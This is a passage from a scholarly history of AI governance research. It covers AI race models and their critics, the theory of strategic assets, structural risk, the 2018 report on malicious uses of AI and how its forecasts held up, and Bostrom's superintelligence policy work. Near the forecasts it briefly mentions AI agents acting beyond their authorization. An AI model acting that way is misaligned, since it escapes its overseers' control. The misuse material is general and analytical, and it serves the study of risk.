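An early objection came from Cambridge. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) accept that competition is real, since companies were competing for a small pool of talented researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. But they worry that either a race or mere talk of one could tempt people to cut corners on safety and governance, or make conflict more likely. The paper shared the best paper award at the 2018 conference on AI, Ethics, and Society.

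Talk of an AI race can start one. Suppose American officials hear that China is racing and start a crash program in response. Chinese officials see the program, conclude that the Americans are racing, and start their own. Even if the first report was wrong, both countries are now racing. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh therefore ask what researchers can do about the risks, and what other ways of describing the development of powerful AI might encourage cooperation.

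Ó hÉigeartaigh had ties to the Oxford institute. Armstrong and colleagues thanked him for helpful discussions of the race model, and he wrote a journal article with Armstrong and Kaj Sotala in 2014. His objection is best understood as a disagreement among people who share the same fear. It doesn't refute any part of the model and arguably adds a cause to it, because hostile talk could raise e. But the objection does apply to the model's presentation, since the abstract describes "a simple model of an AI arms race" although the teams in it have no weapons.

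Dafoe agreed with the Cambridge authors that a race would be dangerous, and in his 2018 agenda he asked how rivals could get out of one. That agreement does not answer the complaint about language. A text that opens with a laboratory close to a breakthrough and countries racing each other may alarm the officials its author hopes to calm.

Other critics dispute the accuracy of the arms race framing. The political scientist Heather Roff wrote in 2019 that it "misrepresents the competition going on among countries". Paul Scharre, a specialist in military technology, quotes her in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) and checks whether the term fits the literature on arms races. He starts from Michael Wallace's definition, which requires abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more rivals. Normal growth is around 4 to 5 percent a year, while growth in an arms race exceeds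 10 percent and may reach 20 or 25.

Military spending on AI fell far short of an arms race. By one estimate, American defence spending on AI research and development was $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of a budget of more than $700 billion. Private companies spent far more, but Scharre notes that most of that money did not go into weapons, which makes the word "arms" even less apt. He also compares AI to electricity and the combustion engine, which spread through whole economies and are not counted like missiles. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he still estimated AI at roughly 1 percent of the American defence budget and described a competition over who can adopt the technology.

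Scharre rejects the label but shares most of Armstrong and colleagues' concerns. He describes military competition in AI as a *security dilemma*, which Robert Jervis defined in 1978 as a situation in which many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make others less safe. If one side automates its forces to react faster, the other may feel it has to follow, until neither has much control over the fighting. Automated trading has already caused sudden crashes in financial markets. Regulators respond by temporarily halting trade, but states have no regulator above them who could pause a war in the same way.

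He also describes a "race to the bottom" on safety, with a better example than the model's. During the development of the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft with tilting rotors, the program carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect, which later caused a crash that killed 19 service members. The program manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests. The case shows that a military can trade safety for speed, as the formula c − s assumes. But the pressure came from a budget, not an enemy, so the case is no evidence for the part of the model about enmity.

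Scharre gives reasons for and against expecting armed forces to behave like the teams in the model. Armed forces have strong institutional motives to field robust and secure equipment, but they also tolerate accidents that few civilian employers would accept. Accidents accounted for nearly 32 percent of deaths among American service members between 2006 and 2020. The model represents both tendencies with a single number.

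Scharre's definition of an arms race does little to weaken the 2018 agenda. Dafoe feared that laboratories and countries would rush toward a decisive technology, which could happen even if defence budgets stayed flat. Both men agree about the danger of careless haste. Scharre's article does weaken the use of "arms race" to suggest that history has already shown how such contests go, because the Anglo-German and Soviet-American cases he mentions involved ships and warheads that each side could count.

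Some critics object to what race language leaves out. Pascal and Hwang's *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race* (2019) calls for a mix of competition and cooperation with China. An essay published by Chatham House (2023), the London institute of international affairs, warns that states in a hurry might treat ethical rules as stepping stones to victory, or ignore them. It also criticizes the race for its narrow and mainly Western idea of progress, which values scale above all else. McInerney's *Yellow Techno-Peril* (2024) examines anti-Chinese racial rhetoric in discussion of the race. An essay from the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, cites Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh in a critique of "AI nationalism". An anthology from Cambridge's Bennett School (2026), with the historian of strategy Lawrence Freedman among its authors, again warns that the race framing can be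 self-fulfilling.

Officials would very probably have heard of an AI race without the Oxford model, though the model may have given the idea some academic respectability. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, American technology and defence firms took up the theme after China published its AI plan in 2017. Mark Zuckerberg told senators in 2018 that restrictions on facial recognition could make the United States fall behind Chinese companies. Firms that want contracts or fewer rules have reasons to talk this way that don't depend on a game-theoretic model.

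### What makes an asset strategic

In *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2020), later published in *Security Studies*, Ding and Dafoe try to narrow the use of the word "strategic", which politicians who believe in a race tend to apply to everything in it. They define strategic assets as those that warrant attention from the highest levels of the state, and they complain that people often use the label to push their own agendas. In their view, importance alone does not justify the label, because the state has a reason to step in only when private firms, left alone, would make choices that are bad for the country as a whole.

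They reduce the theory to a formula: the strategic level of an asset equals importance × externality × nationalization. *Importance* covers military and economic value. *Externality* covers the effects on others that a buyer or seller has no reason to consider. *Nationalization*, used here in an unusual sense, is how far those effects stay within one country instead of spreading to its rivals. Nobody has units for these quantities, so the formula can't produce a meaningful score. But because the three factors are multiplied, an asset that rates zero on any one of them is not strategic at all, however high it rates on the others.

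Bread is vital, but in peacetime a rich country can usually rely on shops and farmers to supply it, so the externality is small. Published basic research has large spillovers, but foreign rivals can use it too, so little of the benefit is national. Naval fuel is different, because a fleet is useless without it and an oil company has no reason to plan for a blockade.

Nitrates, one of Ding and Dafoe's examples, show how an asset can lose its strategic status. Before the First World War, Germany bought nitrates from Chile for fertilizer and explosives. Each importer could reasonably choose the cheapest supplier without considering how a British naval blockade would affect the army. The war made this dependence dangerous. But German chemists had found a way to make nitrogen compounds from air, and once factories could do this on a large scale, Chile's deposits mattered much less. Explosives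 were as important as ever, but Germany no longer depended on a supplier that an enemy could cut off.

Dependence is one of the three logics in the theory. Another applies to industries that are expensive to enter and in which experience builds on itself, so a country that falls behind may never catch up. Chip-making is a plausible example. The third applies to infrastructure, such as an electricity grid, whose benefits spread so widely that no single investor can collect them. These logics call for different remedies. A government can respond to dependence by stockpiling or looking for substitutes, but a stockpile would not help an industry that has lost its engineers.

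For AI, this means that calling the whole technology strategic is not useful by itself. Advanced chips may create a dependence, while an algorithm that anyone can download benefits rivals almost as much as its inventors. The article does not support treating every advance abroad as a loss at home. GovAI hoped the article would move officials away from "especially unhelpful rivalrous industrial policies". It could have the opposite effect, because an official who already wants to restrict trade can pick the logic that suits her and use it to justify the decision.

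Others in the program were sceptical of such restrictions. GovAI reported that, in 2019, Leung, Dafoe and Sophie-Charlotte Fischer studied the history of export controls and found them at best a niche tool for technologies with both civilian and military uses, such as AI. Leung's doctoral thesis, also from 2019, was about how control over aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography had shifted as each technology matured. Scholars can study both subjects without taking a view on whether AI will surpass human intelligence.

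The strategic assets article also drew on political science from outside the group. In *The Algorithms of August* (2018), the political scientist Michael Horowitz described AI as a general purpose technology. He expected many AI arms races, in which the line between civilian and military would be blurred, rather than a single contest between America and China. Ding and Dafoe cite him, and he gave a public talk in Oxford in 2019 at the group's invitation. Ideas therefore moved in both directions, and it is hard to credit either side with all of them.

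At least one summary, Connor Wright's in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021), presented the theory to AI ethics readers. Wright wrote that AI is "not as strategic as you may think". He explained externalities as benefits, which fits infrastructure better than Germany's nitrates, where the problem was a hidden cost. The summary shows that someone thought the article was worth an ethicist's time, but not that any ethicist went on to use it.

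### Attack, defence and structural risk

Security scholars have long argued about whether the weapons of a given period favour attackers or defenders, since war seems more tempting when attack is easy. Garfinkel and Dafoe asked in 2019 how this balance changes when both sides invest more. They modelled ground invasions and cyberattacks and found that in both cases extra investment first helps the attacker and later the defender, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

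Suppose, for example, that a program has ten hidden flaws, that attacker and defender each find any given flaw with probability p, and that the defender repairs whatever she finds. The attacker can use only the flaws he finds and she misses, on average 10 × p × (1 − p). If both search little and p is 0.1, he has 0.9 usable flaws. If both search harder and p reaches 0.5, he has 2.5. At p = 0.9 he has 0.9 again, and at p = 0.99 about 0.1, because the defender now finds nearly everything. The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that repairs arrive in time and that new versions add no new flaws. Where users are slow to install repairs, the defender may never gain this advantage.

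AI software that finds flaws automatically could raise p for both attackers and defenders, so whether it favours attackers would depend on where each side started. Garfinkel and Dafoe wrote in *War on the Rocks* that changes that scale up existing abilities are much easier to analyse than changes that introduce wholly new ones, and that analysts can learn a good deal from studying the first kind. This work is less ambitious than predicting superintelligence, and scholars can test it against cases they already know.

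In the same year, Zwetsloot and Dafoe made a broader proposal in *Lawfare*, a site on law and national security. People in AI safety usually divided risks into accidents, in which a system does something its makers did not want, and misuse, in which someone uses it to do harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added *structural risk*, meaning harm that arises because AI changes people's incentives and their relations with one another. GovAI's summary of the piece was that AI could push even competent and well-meaning leaders toward dangerous choices.

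If AI analysis of data from ocean sensors made nuclear submarines easy to find, two nuclear powers could each begin to doubt that their submarines would survive a surprise attack. In a crisis, each would then have more reason to fire first. This could happen even if the software worked perfectly and nobody used it for a crime. Testing the software for errors would not reveal the danger, because it comes from what the two governments would have to fear from each other.

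Structure can also cause what looks like an ordinary accident. An investigation of the Osprey crash that considered only aerodynamics would miss the funding deadline, and a better rotor would not remove the pressure to skip tests on the next aircraft. This part of the argument suits international relations particularly well because scholars in the field have long explained wars by states' positions relative to each other as well as by their leaders' character. The concept's weakness is its breadth. Almost any harm has a structural cause if one looks far enough back, so the label is useful only when someone can say which incentive changed and how a different arrangement would have prevented the harm.

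The race model fits this scheme. No team in it wants a disaster or makes a mistake. Each team chooses its best response to the others, and the danger comes from the payoffs. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's version reaches readers who would not accept the assumption that the first AI will be powerful.

### Ding's work on China

Ding examined the supposed race from China's side. His 2018 report, *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, appeared when many Americans were reading Beijing's new AI plan as a declaration of rivalry. According to GovAI, a chapter he published on the same theme in 2019 compares the plan with China's earlier science and technology plans, connects it with several national interests, and discusses barriers that could keep China from its goals.

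GovAI noted that in a 2020 podcast about the report, he discussed the clichés that Chinese and Western observers hold about each other and the difference between private companies and government research. That difference is a problem for race models, which use a single "Chinese team" with one capability and one level of enmity to represent firms that want profits, local officials who want growth and a military that wants weapons. If these groups are working toward different goals, an American reader who treats them as one player may mistake several unrelated projects for a race.

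Many of Ding's readers were outside universities. By the end of 2019, his newsletter, *ChinAI*, had over 6,000 subscribers, and *Fortune* and the *Financial Times* had interviewed him. Facts about Chinese AI were scarce in English, and readers could find them useful without sharing FHI's view of the long-term future, or perhaps even knowing about it.

### Did superintelligence keep political scientists away?

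The 2022 introduction by Büthe and colleagues comes closest to a direct comparison. They treated the article on strategic assets as a normal contribution, but mentioned it only in passing and built nothing on its theory. They misdescribed the race model as a rejection of AI.

In *Killer Apps* (2019), Scharre dismissed the idea of a robot uprising but argued that the perception of a race could push countries to deploy unsafe systems. This is close to the central claim of Armstrong and colleagues, without their premise about the first true AI. In this form, the claim was respectable enough for mainstream foreign policy readers. But Scharre could have reached it without their work, because the idea that competitors skimp on safety is familiar from many industries.

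Similar ideas are weak evidence of influence in the case of strategic assets too. In *Digital oil*, published in *International Affairs*, Russell and McGravey (2025) compare chips and AI to oil and want the United States to secure its access to chips. Their concern with supplies a country cannot do without is close to Ding and Dafoe's logic of dependence. But people had called data the new oil for years, and the fear of losing vital imports is far older. The article shows that political scientists still care about the question, but it does not establish that Ding and Dafoe supplied the answer.

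Tallberg and colleagues are the clearest exception to the pattern. They took their point about the danger of a race from an agenda whose stated subject is extreme risks, and its premises about far more capable AI evidently did not stop them from using the part they needed.

Three of the papers in the program's own record in leading journals are not about AI, so counting them as successes of AI governance would overstate how far political science had accepted the new field. In 2020 *International Organization*, among the most prestigious journals in international relations, published "The Suffragist Peace" by Joslyn Barnhart, Robert Trager, Elizabeth Saunders and Dafoe. They combined survey experiments with data on conflicts between states and concluded that votes for women are essential to the peace among democracies. GovAI also listed forthcoming articles in the *Journal of Politics*, on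 whether threatened states believe assurances, and in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, on provocation.

The three articles help explain the difference in reception, because they show that Dafoe and his colleagues knew how to satisfy these journals. All three used experiments, and "The Suffragist Peace" also used records of past conflicts. Research on a technology that does not exist yet can offer neither, and even Garfinkel and Dafoe, who stayed with familiar forms of war, had to rely on simple models. Editors may have been wary of the missing evidence rather than of superintelligence as a subject, but the two are hard to separate because there is no direct evidence about superintelligence.

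The race model had other disadvantages. It began as an eight-page technical report, its authors were not political scientists, and few political scientists read the journal that later published it. Political scientists wrote the work on strategic assets, using vocabulary familiar to their field, and published it in one of the field's own journals. It also came out when rivalry between the United States and China had made technology a central topic. Any of these differences could explain a warmer reception, but because they occurred together, a handful of citing works can't show which of them mattered.

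The discipline's interests have changed as well. In 2025 Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's global policy institute, published *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, with contributions from experts on AI, international relations and national security. The contributors disagree about whether the period before AGI or the race toward it is more dangerous, and whether AGI would upset the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive power into more hands. They agree that traditional arms control is poorly suited to AGI, and one proposal is an "AI cartel" that would keep civilian and military uses apart. A premise like theirs would have looked eccentric in security studies in 2013, but by 2025 AI had advanced so far that scholars could take it up without having read anything from Oxford.

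## The 2018 report on malicious uses of AI

Some members of Dafoe's group also worked on a more immediate subject than races between great powers. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) asked how people might deliberately use AI to harm others within about five years, and how to forecast, prevent or limit the damage. The report was about 100 pages long and had 26 authors. Two of them, Paul Scharre and Heather Roff, later objected to talk of an AI arms race.

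The authors are listed in order of contribution, starting with Miles Brundage of FHI and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Garfinkel and Dafoe are sixth and seventh. Others worked for OpenAI, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (which campaigns for digital rights), the Center for a New American Security (a defence think tank) and the cybersecurity company Endgame. In *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*, Cussins (2018) counted 14 institutions. Her summary appeared on the website of the Future of Life Institute, which helped fund the report, so it is closer to publicity than to independent reception. The project began with a two-day workshop in Oxford in February 2017, and the authors admitted on publication that they still disagreed about many things.

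The report covers only harms that somebody intends, using AI that already exists, at least as a research demonstration, or is plausible within five years. This excludes mass unemployment, wars that fast autonomous weapons might set off by accident, and the "race to the bottom" on safety, for which the report cites Armstrong and colleagues' race model. Brundage and colleagues call these threats real and urgent but leave them to others. They return to much more capable AI only in the conclusion, where they worry that an unskilled person might one day be able to give such a system dangerous goals. Very little else in the report depends on that passage, so readers who considered superintelligence a fantasy could skip it.

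### Cheaper attacks, new attacks

Much of the argument depends on a trade-off that attackers face. *Phishing* means sending fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up money or information, and *spear phishing* means tailoring the message to a particular victim. Generic messages take little effort but rarely work. Tailoring them improves the success rate, but someone has to research the victim and write each message.

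Brundage and colleagues stress two properties of AI. A system is *efficient* if, once trained, it does a task faster or more cheaply than a human, and *scalable* if more computing power or more copies let it do the task many more times. An invented example shows why these properties matter. If a gang sends a million generic messages and one in 100,000 succeeds, it gets 10 victims. With the same effort it could write 200 tailored messages, of which one in 20 succeeds, and get the same number. If software could tailor 100,000 messages equally well, the gang would get 5,000 victims for little extra work. Efficiency alone would save the gang some wages, but scalability would let it target people who weren't worth the effort before.

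"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" predicted three changes. First, AI would expand existing threats, because more people could carry out a given attack, more often and against more targets. A fraudster might not need to speak the victim's language, for example. Second, AI would introduce new threats. Software could imitate a voice or steer a swarm of drones too large for any human team, and attackers could exploit the weaknesses of AI itself, for example by altering a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Third, attacks would typically become more effective, more precisely targeted, harder to trace and more likely to exploit flaws in AI systems. An assassin who used an autonomous weapon wouldn't have to be at the scene or look at the victim, and might therefore be more willing to kill.

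The report divides these threats into digital, physical and political security, and illustrates each with short stories. In a digital example, a woman who manages a security robot opens an infected brochure about model trains, which attackers chose after software studied her online profile. In a physical example, a cleaning robot enters the German finance ministry among the ministry's own machines, recognizes the minister and explodes. In a political example, a prediction system flags a man who has been planning a protest, and police detain him. Brundage and colleagues presented the stories as illustrations and warned that some might not be technically possible within five years.

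AI helps defenders as well as attackers, as spam filters show, and *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* did not predict that attackers would win. It expected defence to succeed where a solution is visible, needs little coordination and is in somebody's interest. It expected protecting people from manipulation to be much harder than protecting computers from intrusion. Governments and large companies could also protect themselves sooner than small firms, poor states and private individuals, who would depend on whatever security came with the products they used. If technology giants provided that security, they would gain still more data and power.

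The report's four main recommendations are modest. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers, and AI researchers should consider misuse when they choose what to work on and warn the people concerned when they foresee harm. The field should borrow methods from disciplines with more experience of *dual-use* technology, which can serve good or harmful ends. The clearest example is *red teaming*, in which an organization has experts attack its own systems to find the flaws before outsiders do. The field should also bring more kinds of people into the discussion.

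The first two recommendations respond to a vicious circle that worried people at the workshop. Officials who don't understand the technology may write bad rules, and researchers who fear for their reputation and funding may avoid the subject, which keeps officials from learning about it. Governments are unlikely to reject this advice, but its influence is hard to trace because a ministry that consults computer scientists about fraud may have got the idea elsewhere.

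### Parliament, police and the British state

The House of Lords committee on AI published its report in April 2018, eight weeks after Brundage and colleagues published theirs. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Lords*, the committee wanted Britain to lead in ethical AI and to reduce the risk of "misuse", and one of its five principles was that AI should never have the autonomous power to "hurt, destroy or deceive" people. That principle could have come from the Oxford workshop, but the committee had many other advisers. Rutland reports in *UK can 'lead way on ethical AI'* that Chris Hankin of Imperial College London advised it on cyber security.

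Brundage and colleagues asked how to train AI researchers to use their work responsibly. In *AI in the UK*, the House of Lords committee made a related point about schools. It regretted that the computing curriculum had lost the social and ethical content its designers first proposed, and recommended restoring it. But a lecturer who had helped design the curriculum told the committee what ministers had left out, so this kind of overlap is weak evidence that Brundage and colleagues influenced the committee.

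A closer parallel is *Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence*, which Europol (the EU's police agency), the UN's crime research institute UNICRI and the security company Trend Micro published in November 2020. Its title is almost the same as the 2018 report's. UNICRI (2020) presented it as a guide for police and policymakers to existing and potential attacks. Williams (2020), in *Cybercriminals are leveraging AI for malicious use*, explained that it treated AI both as a means of attack and as a target. Brundage and colleagues had also drawn this distinction.

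The police report covered a narrower range of attackers. According to Digital Watch's *New report underlines malicious uses of artificial intelligence*, it predicted that criminals would use AI to make profits faster, exploit more victims and invent new kinds of criminal business. The prediction about more victims restates, in policing terms, the 2018 report's argument about expansion. Riehle (2021), in *Report on Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence*, adds that the three organizations saw a strong need to use AI to fight crime. Brundage and colleagues had also counted police use of AI as a possible defence, but cautioned that it would do nothing against authoritarian governments. An agency that serves police forces would naturally be more interested in how police could use AI than in that limitation.

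None of this proves borrowing, since Europol and Trend Micro could learn about online crime from their own cases. The report's link to British policy through Avin, one of its leading authors, is more certain. He was one of five authors of a briefing paper by Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues (2023), which offered the UK government a framework for understanding and responding to AI risks. The Alan Turing Institute's security centre and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, published the paper. It shows that Avin was still advising officials five years after the 2018 report, which is evidence that he had access to them, but not that independent readers found the report persuasive.

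By then the subject no longer depended on its early advocates. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, now begins its research on criminal misuse by asking how AI can help criminals today and what it will be able to do in the future. One of its concerns is that AI could automate crime and extend it to a wider range of targets. This closely resembles the 2018 argument, but most people in security would now describe the problem the same way.

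There is less evidence that universities used the report. A copy of *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* was among the documents for a computer science course at Purdue University in autumn 2020, so at least one teacher outside the authors' institutions probably thought students should see it. Research on AI-enabled crime has since grown at Lancaster, Northumbria and the Turing Institute. It covers many of the same threats but draws on police practice and actual offences, which the 2018 report could not do.

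### Missing probabilities and "techno panic"

The first criticism came on the day of publication, in a blog post titled *What's missing from the Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence report?* (2018). It argues that security professionals define risk as probability multiplied by impact, while Brundage and colleagues repeatedly called things "plausible" without defining the word. The objection is sound. Suppose one attack has a 50 percent chance of happening this year and would cost £1 million, and another has a 0.1 percent chance and would cost £100 million. The expected losses are £500,000 and £100,000, so a city with money for only one defence should probably start with the first. If the city is told only that both attacks are "plausible", it is likely to spend the money on the more frightening one.

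Brundage and colleagues had partly answered this objection in the report itself. They described their work as exploratory and argued that uncertainty and disagreement among experts should not prevent precautions. This is convincing for easy precautions, such as letting researchers report flaws in confidence, but it doesn't help anyone choose between two burdensome ones. The blogger also noted that three of the four recommendations would give more priority, and potentially more money, to AI-related research, and called this a standard tactic among academics.

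Kenan Malik, an *Observer* columnist, argued in The Guardian's *Worry less about the march of the robots, more about techno panic* (2018) that faked images were nothing new, since Photoshop had existed for 30 years and had made the public more sceptical and better at spotting fakes. In his view, fake news spreads because society has fragmented and people accept stories that fit what they already believe, which better detection software would not change. On the exploding robot, he argued that a ministry whose guards let explosives in has a security problem whether a robot or a person carries them, and that recent terrorists had caused more fear by driving cars into crowds than by using advanced technology.

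Malik was probably right about terrorism, at least in the two decades before he wrote, but his answer to the robot story misses part of its point. Brundage and colleagues were arguing that AI could make killing less risky for the attacker. A human bomber usually dies or risks arrest, whereas in the story someone pays cash for a common model of robot and the investigators have no further leads.

Malik also worried that measures to make AI safe might do more harm than the dangers they addressed, because people could come to accept more state surveillance in exchange for safety. Brundage and colleagues had raised, as a question for study, whether researchers should assess the risks of some work before publishing it and perhaps share certain results only with trusted organizations. Malik had the same fear about this idea.

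The complaint that the report focuses on criminals and terrorists and pays too little attention to states and companies is only partly true. The political chapter discusses surveillance in authoritarian states, China's plans for a social credit score, and an experiment in which Facebook altered the news feeds of over half a million users to affect the emotional content of their posts. But the report defines malicious use by the intention to compromise someone's security, and a note in the same chapter sets aside corporate and state control of AI, the concentration of data, and inequality. This exclusion is awkward because one of the defences the report considers likely, protection by technology giants, would increase corporate control.

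The publicity was more alarming than the report itself. The University of Cambridge announced a "clarion call" about a "clear and present danger" and titled another notice *Global AI experts sound the alarm*. It also described threats over the next decade, twice the period the report covered, and Insurance Journal's *Experts Warn on Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) repeated the longer figure two months later. Vice wrote that the workshop had discussed the malicious use of "superhuman artificial intelligence", though its reporter sensibly distinguished swarms of tiny drones, which seemed far off, from cyberattacks and manipulated video, which were already causing trouble. People who knew the report only from such coverage had some reason to think it alarmist.

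### Three forecasts and the record

The five years ended in February 2023. Brundage and colleagues gave no probabilities, so nobody can score their forecasts the way one would score a weather forecaster's. Three of their expectations are still specific enough to check against what has happened.

**Synthetic media.** In 2018, *deepfakes*, videos in which software swaps one person's face for another's, were mostly pornographic. Brundage and colleagues expected fake videos of political leaders, and suggested that a fraudster might "perhaps eventually" pass as someone else in a video chat. By November 2020, according to Williams, deepfakes were the best-known use of AI for attacks. Lawal and Jones report in *AI, the Evolution and Responses to Crime* that criminals now impersonate people on video to obtain bank transfers, so the forecast about fraud was clearly right. These frauds also weaken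 Malik's comparison with Photoshop, because an employee who thinks she is talking to her boss has far less time to be sceptical than someone looking at a doctored photograph.

The report's political warnings are harder to judge. The authors feared that convincing forgeries would erode trust in all recordings and let guilty people dismiss real evidence as fake. A bank can count fraudulent transfers, but a decline in public trust has many causes, and Malik's social explanation may account for much of the decline.

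The report's forecast about automated phishing started from an experiment in which security researchers built a system that wrote tailored messages on Twitter and got many users to click on a link. The report predicted that criminals would do the same on a large scale and that chatbots would win victims' trust in longer conversations. Lawal and Jones describe multilingual chatbots that handle several victims of romance fraud at once, which closely matches the forecast, including its point about language. Research from the Turing Institute, as reported in ITPro's *Law enforcement needs to fight fire with fire on AI threats*, found a substantial acceleration in AI-enabled crime, especially financial crime, phishing and romance scams.

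It is less certain how much of this crime AI has caused. Brundage and colleagues had warned that an outsider often can't tell whether AI, human labour or simple automation produced a phishing campaign. Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime* describes a proposed national taskforce whose work would include collecting data from all British police forces on how criminal groups use AI. If the police still need a new body to collect this data, any national total is likely to be rough.

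**AI-assisted intrusion.** The 2018 report identified no publicly documented attack that used AI, although 62 percent of people surveyed at a hackers' conference expected one within a year. It predicted that criminals and states would adopt what researchers had already demonstrated, and suggested that automated hacking might eventually surpass human hackers, "though perhaps not for some time". By early 2024, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reported that attackers were already using AI and that it would increase the threat from ransomware (software that locks files until the victim pays) over the next two years, according to International Business Times UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus*.

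This confirms that attackers adopted AI, but not the report's most dramatic scenario, in which self-updating ransomware infects hundreds of millions of devices and tens of millions of people pay €300 each. The Centre's assessment also predates the more capable systems of 2025 and 2026, so it gives only a minimum for attackers' use of AI. The 2018 report assumes that a person or organization always chooses the target, so it doesn't cover AI agents that act beyond their authorization.

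All three forecasts were fairly accurate, but they are not a random sample. They concern software, where copying an attack costs almost nothing, and researchers had demonstrated an early version of each by 2018. An exploding cleaning robot requires hardware, explosives and physical access, so success in forecasting fraud is little help in judging whether the authors were right to worry about the robot.

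### A wider audience than the research agenda

The malicious use report reached audiences for whom the research agenda had little to offer. News outlets covered the report widely, and the insurance trade press also wrote about it. The agenda's outside readers were mainly scholars, such as Tallberg and colleagues.

The report's short time horizon probably helped its reception most. The best evidence is the response of a critic, Malik, who compared fears of superintelligence to belief in the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse, which people either share or don't. He called the malicious use report "different" because it dealt with technology that existed or soon would, and he argued with it point by point. If Brundage and colleagues had opened with human extinction, he would presumably have treated the report like fears of superintelligence and not engaged with its arguments.

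The long list of institutions helped too, because few readers would have taken the report for the view of one Oxford institute. The blogger who wrote about what was missing joked that only a fool would criticize a report from "such an august set of bodies", and was struck that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which normally champions openness, had signed a report that questioned it.

The report used vocabulary that was already familiar to the people who would have to act. A fraud investigator knows what phishing is, and a security manager has heard of red teaming, so both could follow the report without first accepting that a new field called AI governance existed. The timing was also lucky. Deepfakes had appeared while the report was still being written, so reporters, including one at Vice, could connect it with a scandal their readers already knew.

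The same qualities meant that people would need the report for only a limited time. An official who wants to know about AI-enabled fraud in 2026 can ask the police or the AI Security Institute, and has little reason to cite a forecast that only ran to 2023. Dafoe's agenda reached fewer people, but many of its questions, such as how rival states could verify an agreement on AI, are still open.

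## Superintelligence as a subject for public policy

The malicious use report discussed much more capable AI only in its last pages, but two other texts from the Future of Humanity Institute focus on more powerful future technologies. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) ask what governments and companies should aim for if machines are about to outperform people in nearly every field. In his 2019 article on the "vulnerable world", Bostrom asks whether today's political order could survive the most dangerous inventions, including AI. Philosophers, security scholars and one of the program's own researchers have objected to the premises of these texts. AI systems released in 2025 and 2026 have weakened some of the objections but barely affected others.

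### Policy aims for a world with superintelligence

Bostrom and colleagues describe a future in which cheap machines replace almost all human labour, including research. Early versions quickly build better ones, and economic growth speeds up, plausibly by several orders of magnitude. They assume this future without arguing that it will happen, and they invite readers who reject the assumption to treat the chapter as an intellectual exercise.

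The group had earlier been more confident. In 2016, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn wrote in *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence* that superintelligence "could plausibly be developed in the coming decades or century". In a 2017 talk to effective altruists, Dafoe said that superhuman AI in strategically relevant fields was likely within several decades. By 2018, the chapter's abstract referred to a "speculative prospect".

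The chapter's method is meant to avoid old arguments about values, such as how much weight a state should give to economic equality. Bostrom and colleagues ask which way people's views should move if superintelligence arrived, wherever they start. If X is the weight a person gives to equality today, and Y stands for the special circumstances of the transition, then her new weight is f<sub>Y</sub>(X). In the simplest case, f adds the same amount to every starting point, so a libertarian who gives equality a weight of 1 out of 10 might move to 2, and a socialist might move from 8 to 9. The chapter calls a collection of such shifts, with different starting points but similar directions, a *vector field*, though the term is a metaphor because nobody has measured the shifts.

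The aims fall into four groups. *Efficiency* means protecting or enlarging the total that people can share, which includes developing AI safely, making rapid progress and avoiding chaos. For example, advanced research might make a "doomsday device" cheap and easy to build. Preventing its use could require intensive global surveillance or a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

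*Allocation* concerns who gets what. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would still share the risk of extinction, so fairness requires that she also share in the benefits if things go well. Bostrom and colleagues think this could become very cheap. An income of $40,000 a year for each of 7.6 billion people costs about $304 trillion, which is 5 percent of an economy of $6 quadrillion. The world economy of 2017 would have to double about six times to reach that size. This would take about two centuries if it doubled every 35 years, as output per person did over the past century, but they cite an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that human-level AI could cut the doubling time to a year or even a month. In a world that rich, it would matter more that the owners of AI gave something than that they gave a lot.

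The *population* aims deal with digital minds, which people could copy at will. If such minds had the vote and one doubled its copies every day, it would control over a million votes in 20 days. A democracy would then have to deny some persons an equal vote, restrict the creation of new persons, or let rich people buy elections by paying for copies. The fourth group, *process*, covers how people make decisions during the transition. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a "super-persuader" that could talk almost anyone into almost any deal. Consent would then no longer show that a deal was fair, and the law might have to require people to have their own AI adviser before agreeing to anything important.

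The method is less neutral than it looks. One of the efficiency aims is the eventual development of safe superintelligence, but someone who thinks nobody should ever build it would want policy to move in the opposite direction. The process aims include either being able to make decisions and impose them globally at great speed or slowing AI down so that ordinary politics can keep up. The chapter treats these as two ways to reach one goal, but a supporter of parliamentary government would accept the second much more readily than the first.

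### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that destroys, by default, the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, but making a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. If anyone could instead have made one from a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass, governments could hardly have banned glass, and somebody would soon have destroyed a city.

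From this Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, draws a conditional claim. If technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Three features define that condition:

- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns.
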